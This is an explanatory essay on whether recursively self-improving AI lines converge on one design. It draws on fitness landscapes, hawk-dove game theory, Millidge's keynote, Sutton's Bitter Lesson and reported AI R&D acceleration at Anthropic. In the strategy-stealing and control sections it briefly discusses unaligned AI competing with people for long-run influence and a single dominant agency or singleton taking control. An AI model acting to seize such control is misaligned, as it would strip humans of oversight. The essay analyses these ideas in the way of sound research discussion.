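# Does recursive improvement converge on one best design, and does lost diversity limit it?

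## The question and the terms it needs

In recursive improvement, each version of a system helps produce the next and also changes how later versions are made. Life improves in this way, since evolution has changed how organisms copy and repair their genes as well as the organisms themselves. So do societies, whose schools train the people who later reform the schools. AI development is now another example, because AI models write a good deal of the code that companies use to build newer models. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. It would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a machine better than itself.

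Good's argument is about how far and how fast such a process might go, and it leaves open where the process leads. Suppose three companies each have an AI system design its successor, each successor designs another, and the three lines run for hundreds of generations without exchanging anything. Would the three final systems share one design, or differ as much as an octopus, a crow and a beech tree? If the lines did grow alike, would the loss of variety slow their improvement?

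AI companies do not agree on what counts as recursive improvement. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some apply the term to any use of AI to help improve models, and others only to AI that does the whole job autonomously. Only the broad sense allows a comparison with evolution and with societies, where no version designs its successor alone. In that sense, the process is already some years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the article that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Ramez Naam, a futurist writing on the blog Noahpinion, divides the range of recursive improvement into five types. The first is higher productivity for human researchers, the next three bring growing autonomy with diminishing returns, and the fifth is a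 runaway loop.

A design is the full specification of a system, such as an organism, an institution or an AI program. An AI model's architecture is the part of its design that developers fix before training, namely which components the model has and how they connect. Training then sets the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, which are also part of the design. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have different designs.

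Convergence means that independent lines of development become alike. They must be independent because a company that copies a rival's method will produce a similar model, and that similarity is little evidence of what either company would have built alone. Diversity is how much the designs or ideas present at one time differ. It depends on what is being compared, since a thousand copies of one model working on a thousand problems differ in their tasks but not in their design.

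### A landscape with two peaks

Fitness is how strongly selection favours a design, and is usually measured by the design's share of descendants or resources. A fitness landscape is a map that assigns a fitness to each possible design. If similar designs are next to each other on the map, good designs appear as peaks. A row of nine designs is enough to show the main difficulty.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
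|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

One kind of search compares the current design with its immediate neighbours, moves to the best of them if that is an improvement, and otherwise stops. Starting from design 1, it moves to design 2 and then to design 3, which has a fitness of 6. It stops there because both neighbours are worse, even though design 8 has a fitness of 9. Design 3 is a local optimum, which means it is better than all its near variants but not the best overall. The search ends at design 3 if it starts from any of the first five designs, and at design 8 if it starts from any of the last four.

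To get from design 3 to design 8 by single steps, a search would have to accept designs 4, 5 and 6, with fitnesses of 5, 3 and 4, before it reached design 7, the first improvement on design 3. The three poor designs are stepping stones, which have little value in themselves but lead to something better. A search that always takes the best next step will never use them.

Such a search only exploits, meaning that it uses the best option known. Exploration means trying options of unknown value. Suppose four searches start from designs picked independently at random. Each has a 4/9 chance of starting on the slope of the higher peak, so the probability that at least one finds design 8 is 1 − (5/9)⁴, or about 90%. If all four start from the same randomly picked design, the probability is 4/9, or about 44%, the same as for one search. Both cases take the same effort, so the difference comes entirely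 from the diversity of the starting points.

A search can also leave the lower peak by taking longer steps. If it could compare designs up to four places away, it would find design 7 from design 3 and then move on to design 8 without help from other searches. This matters for recursive improvement because a process that improves its own tools may lengthen its own step. Whether a design is a local optimum therefore depends on how the search varies designs as well as on the landscape, and a design that traps an early version of the process may not trap a later one.

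The row is a simplification. Each design in it has only one or two neighbours, while a real design has an enormous number, and more neighbours may mean more ways to keep improving. The fitness values in the row are also fixed, whereas in nature and in markets they often change. Under frequency-dependent selection, for example, a design's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are.

### The end-point claim and the exploration claim

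Most discussions of the subject involve two claims, which writers often treat as one. The end-point claim is about whether there is one final design on which separate lines of improvement converge. The exploration claim is that improvement needs diversity, so a process whose designs or ideas have become too alike stops finding improvements even when better designs exist.

The claim that variety is useful and the claim that it will last are logically independent, so a person can consistently accept both, either one or neither. In the row of nine designs, for example, variety is useful but doesn't last. The row has exactly one best design, design 8, and scattered searches are about twice as likely to find it as searches that start together. Once every line has reached design 8, the diversity that helped them get there is gone, and no better design is left to find.

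| | Improvement needs diversity | Improvement does not need diversity |
|---|---|---|
| **One final design** | One peak is the highest of several, and searches with short steps find it reliably only from scattered starting points. | There is a single peak with an unbroken slope, or the search has a step long enough to cross every valley. |
| **No single final design** | New peaks keep appearing, and a process that has narrowed to one kind of design cannot reach them. | Several peaks are equally high. Each line climbs the nearest one unaided, and the lines end apart. |

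The combinations also have different implications for a developer. If there is one final design and the search for it needs diversity, variety is worth maintaining only until the search succeeds. If there is no final design and diversity is still necessary, giving it up hinders improvement at every stage. If any single line can reach the same best design without help from others, a second line can at most speed up the search or serve as a backup. If single lines reach different designs without help, variety persists even if no one protects it.

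Salvaggio's essay is a recent example of the exploration claim. He observes that AI agents currently run as many instances of the same training, and argues that recursion among them needs diverse input. Without it, he expects something like the howl of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. His main evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that were clearly failing. This is poor exploration, but the experiment, as Salvaggio describes it, did not compare uniform groups of agents with varied ones, so it supports a claim about diversity only indirectly. Even if that claim is true, it does not settle whether there is one final design.

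### Respects in which AI systems can converge

The statement that AI systems are converging is incomplete until it specifies a respect. Four are in play:

- Internal representations, the numerical patterns in which a model encodes its inputs. Two models are alike in this respect if they treat the same things as similar, for instance if both encode "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "spoon".
- Outputs, meaning the answers, text or actions that the systems produce.
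- Architecture, the components and connections that developers settle before training.
- Control, where one agent comes to direct all the systems, whatever their designs. The limiting case is a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level with no rival able to oppose it.

Convergence in one of these does not imply convergence in another. Two models with the same architecture will give quite different outputs if one has trained on French case law and the other on chess games. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up the answer in a table use different methods but produce identical outputs. Two models may encode the same request in much the same way, but one answers and the other refuses because their developers trained them to follow different policies. Control is the least closely tied to the others. If a thousand rival firms each ran a copy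 of one model, design would have converged completely without any concentration of control. Control could also be concentrated without convergence in design, if a single government ran a thousand different models.

Equal performance is even weaker evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the performance of top models as converging, based on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings between 1,481 and 1,503. By the standard formula for such ratings, a gap of 22 points means the leader would win about 53 of every 100 contests with the fourth-placed model. But a rating is at most a rough stand-in for fitness, and even designs with equal fitness can lead to different peaks. In the row of nine, designs 2 and 6 both have a fitness of 4, but a search from design 2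 ends on the lower peak and a search from design 6 ends on the higher one.

### How far AI now helps to build AI

The most detailed outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assists researchers who remain in control. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's tentative figure for AI's share as about 80%. He adds that the estimated acceleration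 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The developers' figures are self-reported. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, which, the Los Angeles Times explains, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam's reading of the two companies' charts is more modest. Anthropic's shows no research task that AI completed autonomously, and OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 80% of the time only on research tasks of roughly 15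 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that progress may also be getting harder to track (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). People still direct the research at both companies, so neither has yet produced the unaided line of successors that the question is about. The figures also measure speed, which doesn't settle either claim, because a search that climbs from design 1 twice as fast still stops at design 3.

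## The view that improvement has no single end point

Natural selection has acted on life for more than three billion years without producing one organism that replaces all the others. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked why no "uber-organism" has killed its rivals and spread everywhere. His hardest case is plankton, which compete intensely and live on sunlight in water that is much the same from place to place. If competition alone led to one best design, the ocean should hold one kind of plankton, but it holds a great many. The sea is less uniform than Millidge suggests, since light fades with depth and nutrients vary with the season, but this does not fully resolve the puzzle.

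### Trade-offs and environments

An organism has limited energy, so energy used for one trait is unavailable for another. Bryson and Stewart (2018), in *Diversity versus Structure*, describe a trade-off between producing many offspring and each individual's chance of persisting. Species, and even individuals within a species, balance the two in very different ways.

Trade-offs rule out a design that is best at everything. They do not rule out a single winner, because one compromise may still do best overall. Suppose that three designs of plankton have these fitnesses:

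| Design | In cold water | In warm water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold specialist | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Warm specialist | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Generalist | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If currents carry individuals around so that each spends half its life in each kind of water, the generalist outscores both specialists by 6 to 5 and they die out. If individuals stay where they began, each specialist beats the generalist by 9 to 6 at home, and two designs survive. Lasting variety therefore requires trade-offs and environments that differ and stay fairly separate. It also requires generalists to score lower than specialists do at home, because a generalist that scored 10 in both kinds of water would win under either arrangement.

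Millidge adds that returns usually diminish, so each further gain in a trait is worth less than the last. He uses this mainly to argue that a single self-improving AI system is unlikely to pull far ahead of its rivals. He thinks that would require returns to intelligence that at least keep pace with the investment. Diminishing returns may well restrain a leader, but they don't explain variety well, because where every trait has diminishing returns, a balanced design often does better than a specialized one.

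### Hawks and doves

Rivals are also part of an organism's environment, and they change as selection acts on them. The online text *evolutionary biology* uses stags as an example. Heavy antlers bring quick, safe victories while few stags have them. Once most stags have them, fights escalate, and a stag that puts less energy into antlers may survive more winters and leave more offspring. This is frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge considers it the main reason ecosystems stay diverse, because when one species does very well, all the others can gain by specialising against it.

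Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, put this kind of reasoning into mathematical form. They wanted to explain why animals with dangerous weapons rarely use them on their own species. Male snakes of many species wrestle without biting, and Arabian oryx have to kneel to point their horns at each other. Maynard Smith and Price showed that such restraint can benefit the individual, whereas biologists had usually explained it as good for the species. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of a population has adopted it, no mutant strategy has higher fitness.

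The hawk-dove game is a simpler version of their model. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of injury of 6, the formulas in *Evolutionary game theory* give these average payoffs:

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (2 − 6)/2 = −2 | 2 |
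| Dove | 0 | 2/2 = 1 |

Let p be the share of hawks in the population. On average, a hawk earns −2p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 4p, and a dove earns 1 − p. When hawks are rare, a hawk earns nearly 2 and a dove nearly 1, so hawks spread. When almost every animal is a hawk, a hawk earns nearly −2 and a dove nearly 0, so doves spread. The population can settle only where both types earn the same. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* explains this rule. Setting 2 − 4p equal to 1 − p gives p = 1/3, where both types earn 2/3. Carr's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2025) gives the more general result that the stable share of hawks is V/C whenever the loss from an injury, C, is greater than the value of a win, V.

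In a population made up only of doves, every animal would earn 1, which is 50% more than in the stable mix. But a single hawk among them would earn 2, so selection leads the population away from the all-dove state, even though every animal would be better off there. The row of nine designs cannot represent this because each design's fitness is fixed.

Stronger selection does not eliminate either type at the stable mix, because both types have the same payoff there. In the replicator equation, the standard model of selection, a type's share grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. If p is the share of hawks and s is the strength of selection, p changes at the rate s × p(1 − p)(1 − 3p). Close to the stable mix, any gap between p and 1/3 shrinks at a rate of 2s/3. Doubling the strength of selection therefore halves the time the population takes to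 return, with half of a small disturbance disappearing in about 1.04 units of time when s is 1 and about 0.52 when s is 2.

That result assumes continuous change. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three step-by-step processes that all approximate the replicator equation when the steps are small. It uses two-choice games in which crowding makes a choice less attractive. In the model of biological reproduction, the population reached equilibrium however large the steps were. When individuals instead copied more successful ones, large steps could make the equilibrium unstable and even produce chaos. Applied to the hawk-dove numbers above, the copying rule multiplies a small gap by 1 − 2s/3 at each step. If s is 1, a third of the gap remains after one step, but if s is above 3, each overshoot is larger than the last. *Chaos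 and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011) also reports cycles and chaos for large payoffs in a family of games that includes hawk-dove. Stronger selection therefore speeds the return to equilibrium only up to a point, though both types can survive even without a steady mix.

A more serious limitation is that frequency dependence does not always preserve variety. Maynard Smith and Price simulated five strategies, with 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other. The Retaliator strategy fought harmlessly unless its opponent attacked dangerously. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other, and no other strategy did better against them. They expected Retaliators, or a close variant that occasionally tests its opponent, to make up most of the population, with mutation keeping the other strategies at low levels.

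Even a stable mix of behaviours can come from a single design. Maynard Smith and Price found that in contests of endurance, where the animal that holds out longer wins, no fixed persistence time is stable, because an animal that persists slightly longer does better. The stable population could contain different genetic types, or it could consist of individuals that each vary their behaviour from contest to contest. Similarly, in the hawk-dove game, a population of identical animals that each play hawk a third of the time would show the same proportions as one in which a third of the animals always play hawk. The game establishes only that one fixed behaviour does not take over.

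### Niche construction

The hawk-dove game has a fixed list of types, so separate populations that play it all settle at the same mix, with no new types left to discover. Niche construction removes that restriction. Millidge argues that a species creates niches for others just by being present. A tree provides shade for ferns and wood for beetles, and the beetles are food for woodpeckers. Each new species changes the selection pressures on the others and may make a previously useless design useful.

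How far this goes depends on how many niches each new design creates. Suppose the average is r, and another new design fills each niche. If r is 0.5, one original design leads to two in total, including itself. If r is 0.9, the total is ten. The branching can go on forever only if r is 1 or more. r must also be net of the niches that new designs destroy, as farmers destroy niches when they clear a forest. Millidge does not estimate r, and he expects niche construction to produce a balance among many species, which is a weaker claim than endless branching. Experiments on bacteria kept under constant laboratory conditions offer one test of whether new niches appear.

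### Specialists, local knowledge and institutions

Trade gives people a reason to specialize in different work. Suppose that Ana can make 12 loaves or 6 tools in a day, and Ben can make 4 loaves or 1 tool. Ana is better at both, but she gives up only 2 loaves to make a tool, while Ben gives up 4. If Ben bakes and trades Ana 3 loaves for each tool, both are better off than if they worked alone. This effect, called comparative advantage, means that a less able producer can still be useful alongside one who is better at everything. The argument assumes that Ana's time is scarce. If she could copy herself, and a copy cost no more to keep than Ben, the copy would outproduce him at either job. AI programs can be copied, so comparative advantage is weaker support for lasting variety among them than among people.

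The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a different reason why one mind could not run everything. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper may know which steamers are sailing half-empty, and an estate agent may know which houses are briefly for sale. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together items whose differences matter for a decision. He concluded that the people on the spot must decide, and that they can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared.

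Hayek accepted that a body of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. His case for spreading decisions among many agents rests on conditions that keep changing and on knowledge too scattered to collect in time. The case is strong, but it has little bearing on whether the agents need different designs. Identical clerks in a thousand towns would each learn things that the others did not know. Faster communication could also reduce the advantage of the person on the spot, although someone would still have to notice, for example, that a steamer was half-empty.

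Institutions come closer to being designs. Family farms, law partnerships, universities and listed companies coexist in the same economies, and each suits some kinds of work better than others. A partnership can work well where clients depend on the judgement of a few professionals, but it would struggle to raise the money for a steelworks. As with the plankton, this variety lasts only if the tasks stay different and no general-purpose form becomes nearly as good at every task as the specialised ones.

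### Many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, applied the argument to intelligence in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He rejected the picture of a ladder with insects near the bottom, people higher up and AI above them. Every living species comes from the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so he considered a cockroach as highly evolved as a person. He described intelligence as a bundle of many abilities. A squirrel can remember where several thousand acorns are for years, which no person can do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expected AI to branch into many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than people at some things. He thought no single one would be better at everything because, as he wrote of engineering, "You can only have tradeoffs".

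A blog reply, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, found Kelly's argument unconvincing, and the argument does have a gap. Even if minds cannot be ranked on a single ladder, one could still beat another on every dimension. If two minds had unrelated scores on ten abilities, the chance that one would lead on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. The chance is much higher if the abilities tend to rise together. Kelly's conclusion therefore depends more on his claim about trade-offs than on the number of dimensions. He also wrote before general-purpose language models, a single one of which can translate, write code and answer legal questions. These models make it harder to assume that a generalist must be mediocre at each task, though they do not show that trade-offs vanish.

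*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a more radical position, pluralism. Pluralists hold that intelligence belongs to a particular combination of agent, body and environment, and that no single mathematical framework covers all its forms. On this view, "the most intelligent design" has no meaning until someone specifies the environment. But competitors in the same environment could still end up alike, so pluralism supports variety only to the extent that environments differ.

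The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make the most direct application to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They argue that developers concentrate too much on building one best model, and that the future of transformative AI is "fundamentally many, not one". They say diverse groups search more of a problem and are slower to settle on a misleading answer. Such groups can also have some members be cautious and others bold, while a single investigator has to trade caution against boldness. They argue that these benefits come from the structure of hard problems and so apply to machines as well as people, since a false lead that misleads one model may not mislead another with different training.

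Singer and Garzino Demo set a demanding standard for diversity. They favour combining models with different data and architectures, some of them in groups that work separately. Many large models send different parts of their input to different components, called experts, but these do not qualify because they train together towards one objective and share blind spots. Asking a model to criticise itself is also not enough, since a gap in its training data will usually affect the critic too. Yet Singer and Garzino Demo also count differently prompted copies of one model as a useful form of diversity, which fits awkwardly with their doubts about self-criticism.

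Their case mainly concerns the exploration claim. In one of their examples, most researchers attributed peptic ulcers to stomach acid, but a few kept studying bacteria, which led to the correct explanation. Variety helped the search reach one answer, as it did in the row of nine designs. A diverse team of AI models might likewise discover a single best design for its successors.

### The human exception

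The main objection to this view is that humans live in deserts, in the Arctic and at sea with much the same body and brain. Other lineages have mostly entered new habitats by evolving new bodies, while humans have done it by making new tools, such as submarines. If one general ability can replace so many special ones, a sufficiently capable mind might escape the trade-offs that keep species distinct.

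One reply is that the ability never belonged to a single mind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that human intelligence is already collective. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct the whole. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. By this account, societies settled the Arctic using inherited techniques for clothing and hunting, which differed from those of desert peoples. Variety had moved from bodies into cultures and occupations. Their evidence from AI supports the view less well. They report that some reasoning models do better by simulating a debate among several perspectives, but that debate takes place inside one model.

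Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, replies that human intelligence looks general only in comparison with the other minds people have met, and may be a small part of the range of possible minds. Defenders can also point out that a species can enter a niche without driving out the others there. People depend on crops and gut bacteria, and their cities provide habitats for rats and pigeons. Many large animals have fared much worse, so human generality has both created and destroyed niches for other designs.

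The appeal to culture shows that human success relied on varied knowledge, but it does not show that varied designs are needed, because a fisherman and a surgeon have brains of the same basic kind. The argument meets the objection only if generality still requires substantial resources as designs improve. There is some reason to expect this, since Bryson and Stewart observe that intelligence varies widely in nature, and it would be odd for so many species to lack an ability that was always useful and required no extra resources. But an energy demand that matters to a squirrel may matter little to an AI system with a much larger energy supply.

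The argument also holds only if flexible designs do not absorb the strategies of the others. Suppose that a third type joins the hawk-dove game. It fights like a hawk if it reaches the resource first, which happens half the time, and otherwise behaves like a dove. At the stable mix of hawks and doves it earns 2/3, the same as its rivals, but against its own kind it avoids injury and averages 1. Once it is common, a hawk averages 0 against it and a dove 1/2, so neither can return, and a single conditional rule has replaced both types. General intelligence might be a rule of this sort on a much larger scale.

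Millidge answers that a leader more powerful than any one rival is still far from being more powerful than all of them together, so the rivals can combine against it. This gives us reason to doubt that one agent would gain control, but less reason to expect different designs, because a coalition of identical rivals could also resist the leader.

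## The view that selection and scale lead to one design

Millidge credits frequency-dependent selection with keeping ecosystems diverse, but he has also described the conditions under which it would no longer do so. He starts from a population in which each design has a fixed score S and a share proportional to exp(βS), where β is the strength of selection. If β is zero, every design has the same share. As β grows, the population concentrates on the highest score.

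For two designs with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, the ratio of the shares is exp(0.1β). At β = 10 this is about 2.7, so the better design has 73% of the population and the other 27%. At β = 100 the better design leads by about 22,000 to 1. With a smaller gap, the same concentration takes much stronger selection:

| β | Scores 1.0 and 0.9 | Scores 1.0 and 0.999 | Scores 1.0 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
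| 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10,000 | more than 10⁴³⁴ to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Designs with equal scores coexist no matter how strong selection is. Some of these ties are trivial. For example, a routine for multiplying two matrices runs just as fast whether the matrices are called A and B or M and N. Other ties allow real differences that don't affect a design's success. Designs with nearly equal scores also coexist for some time. If a trait's score falls with the square of its distance from the best value, selection must become 100 times stronger to make the trait's spread ten times narrower.

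Weak selection can have the same effect if it lasts long enough. With fixed scores and equal starting shares, the replicator equation gives Millidge's formula, with β equal to the strength of selection multiplied by the time it has acted. But the formula leaves out how hard it is to get from one design to another. In the row of nine designs, a large β would put almost the whole population on design 8, even though searches that start on the lower slope never get there. The model therefore describes where improvement ends once something has explored all the designs, but not whether that exploration needs diversity.

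### A trait that always pays

The model's weak point is its fixed scores, because a trait's fitness can depend on how common it is. A hawk, for example, loses its advantage over doves once hawks are common. Millidge answers that this frequency dependence would end if some trait raised fitness whatever rivals did. He suggests general intelligence as such a trait and gives human tool-making as an example, though he considers the condition very demanding.

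Suppose that a third type, the strategist, joins the hawk-dove game and can predict its opponent well enough to earn more than either rival in every kind of meeting:

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove | Meets a strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strategist | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The strategist leads by at least 0.5 in each column, so it scores highest against any mix of opponents. If s is 1 in the replicator equation, the ratio of strategists to the other two types combined grows at least as fast as exp(0.5t), where t is time. Starting from one animal in 1,000, strategists would reach 999 in 1,000 within 28 units of time. They replace the stable mix of hawks and doves, so the outcome is the same as in the model with fixed scores.

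However, a dominant trait does not guarantee a single design. Two minds with different structures could be equally intelligent, and if intelligence were all that mattered, they would have equal scores and coexist at any β. For one design to win, one way of building intelligence must also yield more of it from the same resources than any other. That advantage must hold at every higher level of ability too, because a trait that helps a squirrel compete with other squirrels may stop helping far above human ability.

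### Strategy stealing

The main argument that intelligence might help against every rival is called strategy stealing. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

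In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) applied the idea to competition between people and "unaligned" AI systems, whose goals conflict with human goals. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy for gaining a similar amount of influence. He intended this as a premise for other arguments, such as the argument that a particular kind of AI would lead to an acceptable outcome.

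If this held exactly, a group that began with a tenth of the world's resources could expect to keep about a tenth of the influence. Christiano's version therefore allows everyone to adopt the same strategies while control stays divided among them.

Millidge applies the idea to agents of unequal ability and reaches nearly the opposite result. He supposes that if agent A is more intelligent than agent B, A can use all of B's strategies and others as well. A can therefore at least match B in every niche. To displace B, however, A must also gain something from its extra strategies, because otherwise the two would be tied and could coexist.

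Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. He also worried that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes would lose to one that plans without such limits. Christiano replied that users could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence they could use later, and that their AI would know which resources were worth having because it had learned from a still smarter AI. His reply depends on people being able to build such an AI and keep it on their side. If they can't, his version fails but Millidge's becomes more plausible, because a leader whose strategies nobody else can copy will keep its lead.

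Even complete strategy stealing would not make everything uniform. Millidge expects a dominant mind to create specialists for each niche, much as a human body contains neurons, liver cells and immune cells. These cells look and behave very differently but carry almost the same genome and cannot live independently of the body. If the dominant mind replaced its rivals with such specialists, it would lose the internalisation gap, meaning any benefit of many independent minds that one mind cannot reproduce inside itself.

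### What copying and scale add

Errors in biological copying keep inferior designs in existence. If 1% of a design's offspring turn out as a variant with 10% lower fitness, the variant settles at a tenth of the population (1%/10%), where selection removes it as fast as errors create it. A computer can copy an AI model's weights, the numbers set by training, and check that every one is correct. With no copying errors, the variant's share would fall to zero, and new variants would appear only when a person or an AI system chose to make them.

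AI systems can also exchange parts. A human brain has to contain all of a person's abilities, because speech is far too slow to transfer a skill directly. But an AI system could load another system's weights, or a module for a particular task, much as bacteria take up genes from unrelated bacteria. This would be easier if different models represented the world in similar ways, which is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Exchange makes lineages more alike by spreading useful modules to every lineage that can load them. It also allows new combinations, since 20 optional modules can be combined in about a million ways.

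Training costs favour uniformity more directly. Suppose training a model from scratch costs 1,000 units and adapting a copy to one task costs 1. Ten organisations that each train their own model spend 10,000 units in total. If one trains a model and all ten adapt copies of it, they spend 1,010. Separate training is worthwhile only if each organisation's own model is worth at least 899 units more to it than an adapted copy. Spending more on a single training run brings diminishing returns, but each extra copy spreads the cost of that run over more users.

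Organisations that train their own models have reason to imitate a method that has worked, because a failed run is expensive. Models that help build their successors may also pass on their own data and methods. Even so, ten copies of a model adapted to ten tasks may behave quite differently while sharing the same architecture and most of the same weights.

Uniformity that comes from copying is also weak evidence that the shared design is the best. If the first successful line had stopped at design 3 in the row of nine, easy copying would have spread design 3.

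Stronger evidence comes from cases where general models have beaten specialised ones. Millidge once predicted that specialisation would matter more as AI advanced. He now says the last few years have falsified this fairly convincingly, because single general systems have become more dominant as their abilities have grown.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such contest. OpenAI started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, and gave it extra training on code to make o1-ioi, a specialist for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. The specialist also used a selection procedure designed by people. For each part of a problem, it generated 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose up to 50 submissions per problem. It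 scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 submissions picked at random. OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same problems. With the same submission limit and a much simpler selection rule, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

o3 also learned part of the specialist's method without being given it. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program to check the output of its faster one. On CodeForces, a website for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673. The specialised o1-ioi reached 2,214, and o3, the next general model, reached 2,724. This suggests that a specialist's lead may last only until the next general model. However, OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, so the comparison does not show that a general model would win with equal computing power.

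### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, had already described a related pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that take advantage of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers build in what they know because it helps during a project. Over a longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that cannot.

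His examples come from several fields. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, through learning from self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later improved on those methods using even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

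In his essay, Sutton makes a strong case for general methods, but he does not claim that one architecture will win. He names two broad classes of method, search and learning, and the successful systems in his examples were built very differently. A chess program that examines millions of positions has little in common with a network that recognises photographs. The later spread of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is separate evidence for convergence on one design. Sutton did not predict it, and his argument does not depend on it.

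A general method also does not have to produce similar minds. Sutton thought that the contents of minds were endlessly complex and researchers should build in only methods for discovering them. Two systems that use the same learning method in different environments may discover different things. Natural selection is also a single general method, and it has produced millions of species.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept Sutton's lesson but still argue for specialized systems. They distinguish between knowing about a domain and concentrating on it. For example, they expect that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. They also reject the idea of a single dominant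 architecture, which would imply that AI stops evolving once someone finds that architecture.

### Costs, positions and specialists

The case for one design assumes that intelligence stays cheap relative to its benefits. Suppose that each doubling of a system's intelligence doubles its running cost, starting from 1 unit, and adds 10 units of benefit in a demanding job or 3 in a simple one. Benefit minus cost is then:

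| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding job | −1 | 8 | 16 | 22 | 24 | 18 |
| Simple job | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 | −17 |

The best system for the demanding job has four doublings and the best for the simple job has two, so more intelligence is not always better. But, as with the plankton, any lasting variety comes from the difference between the jobs.

Defenders of convergence can reply that running costs keep falling. At a tenth of the running cost, the best systems would have seven doublings for the demanding job and five for the simple one. Using the larger system for the simple job would then lose 3.6 units, compared with 6 before, and avoiding a second training run could easily save more than that. Lower running costs therefore weaken the case for separate designs but don't eliminate it, especially in work where small savings decide who survives.

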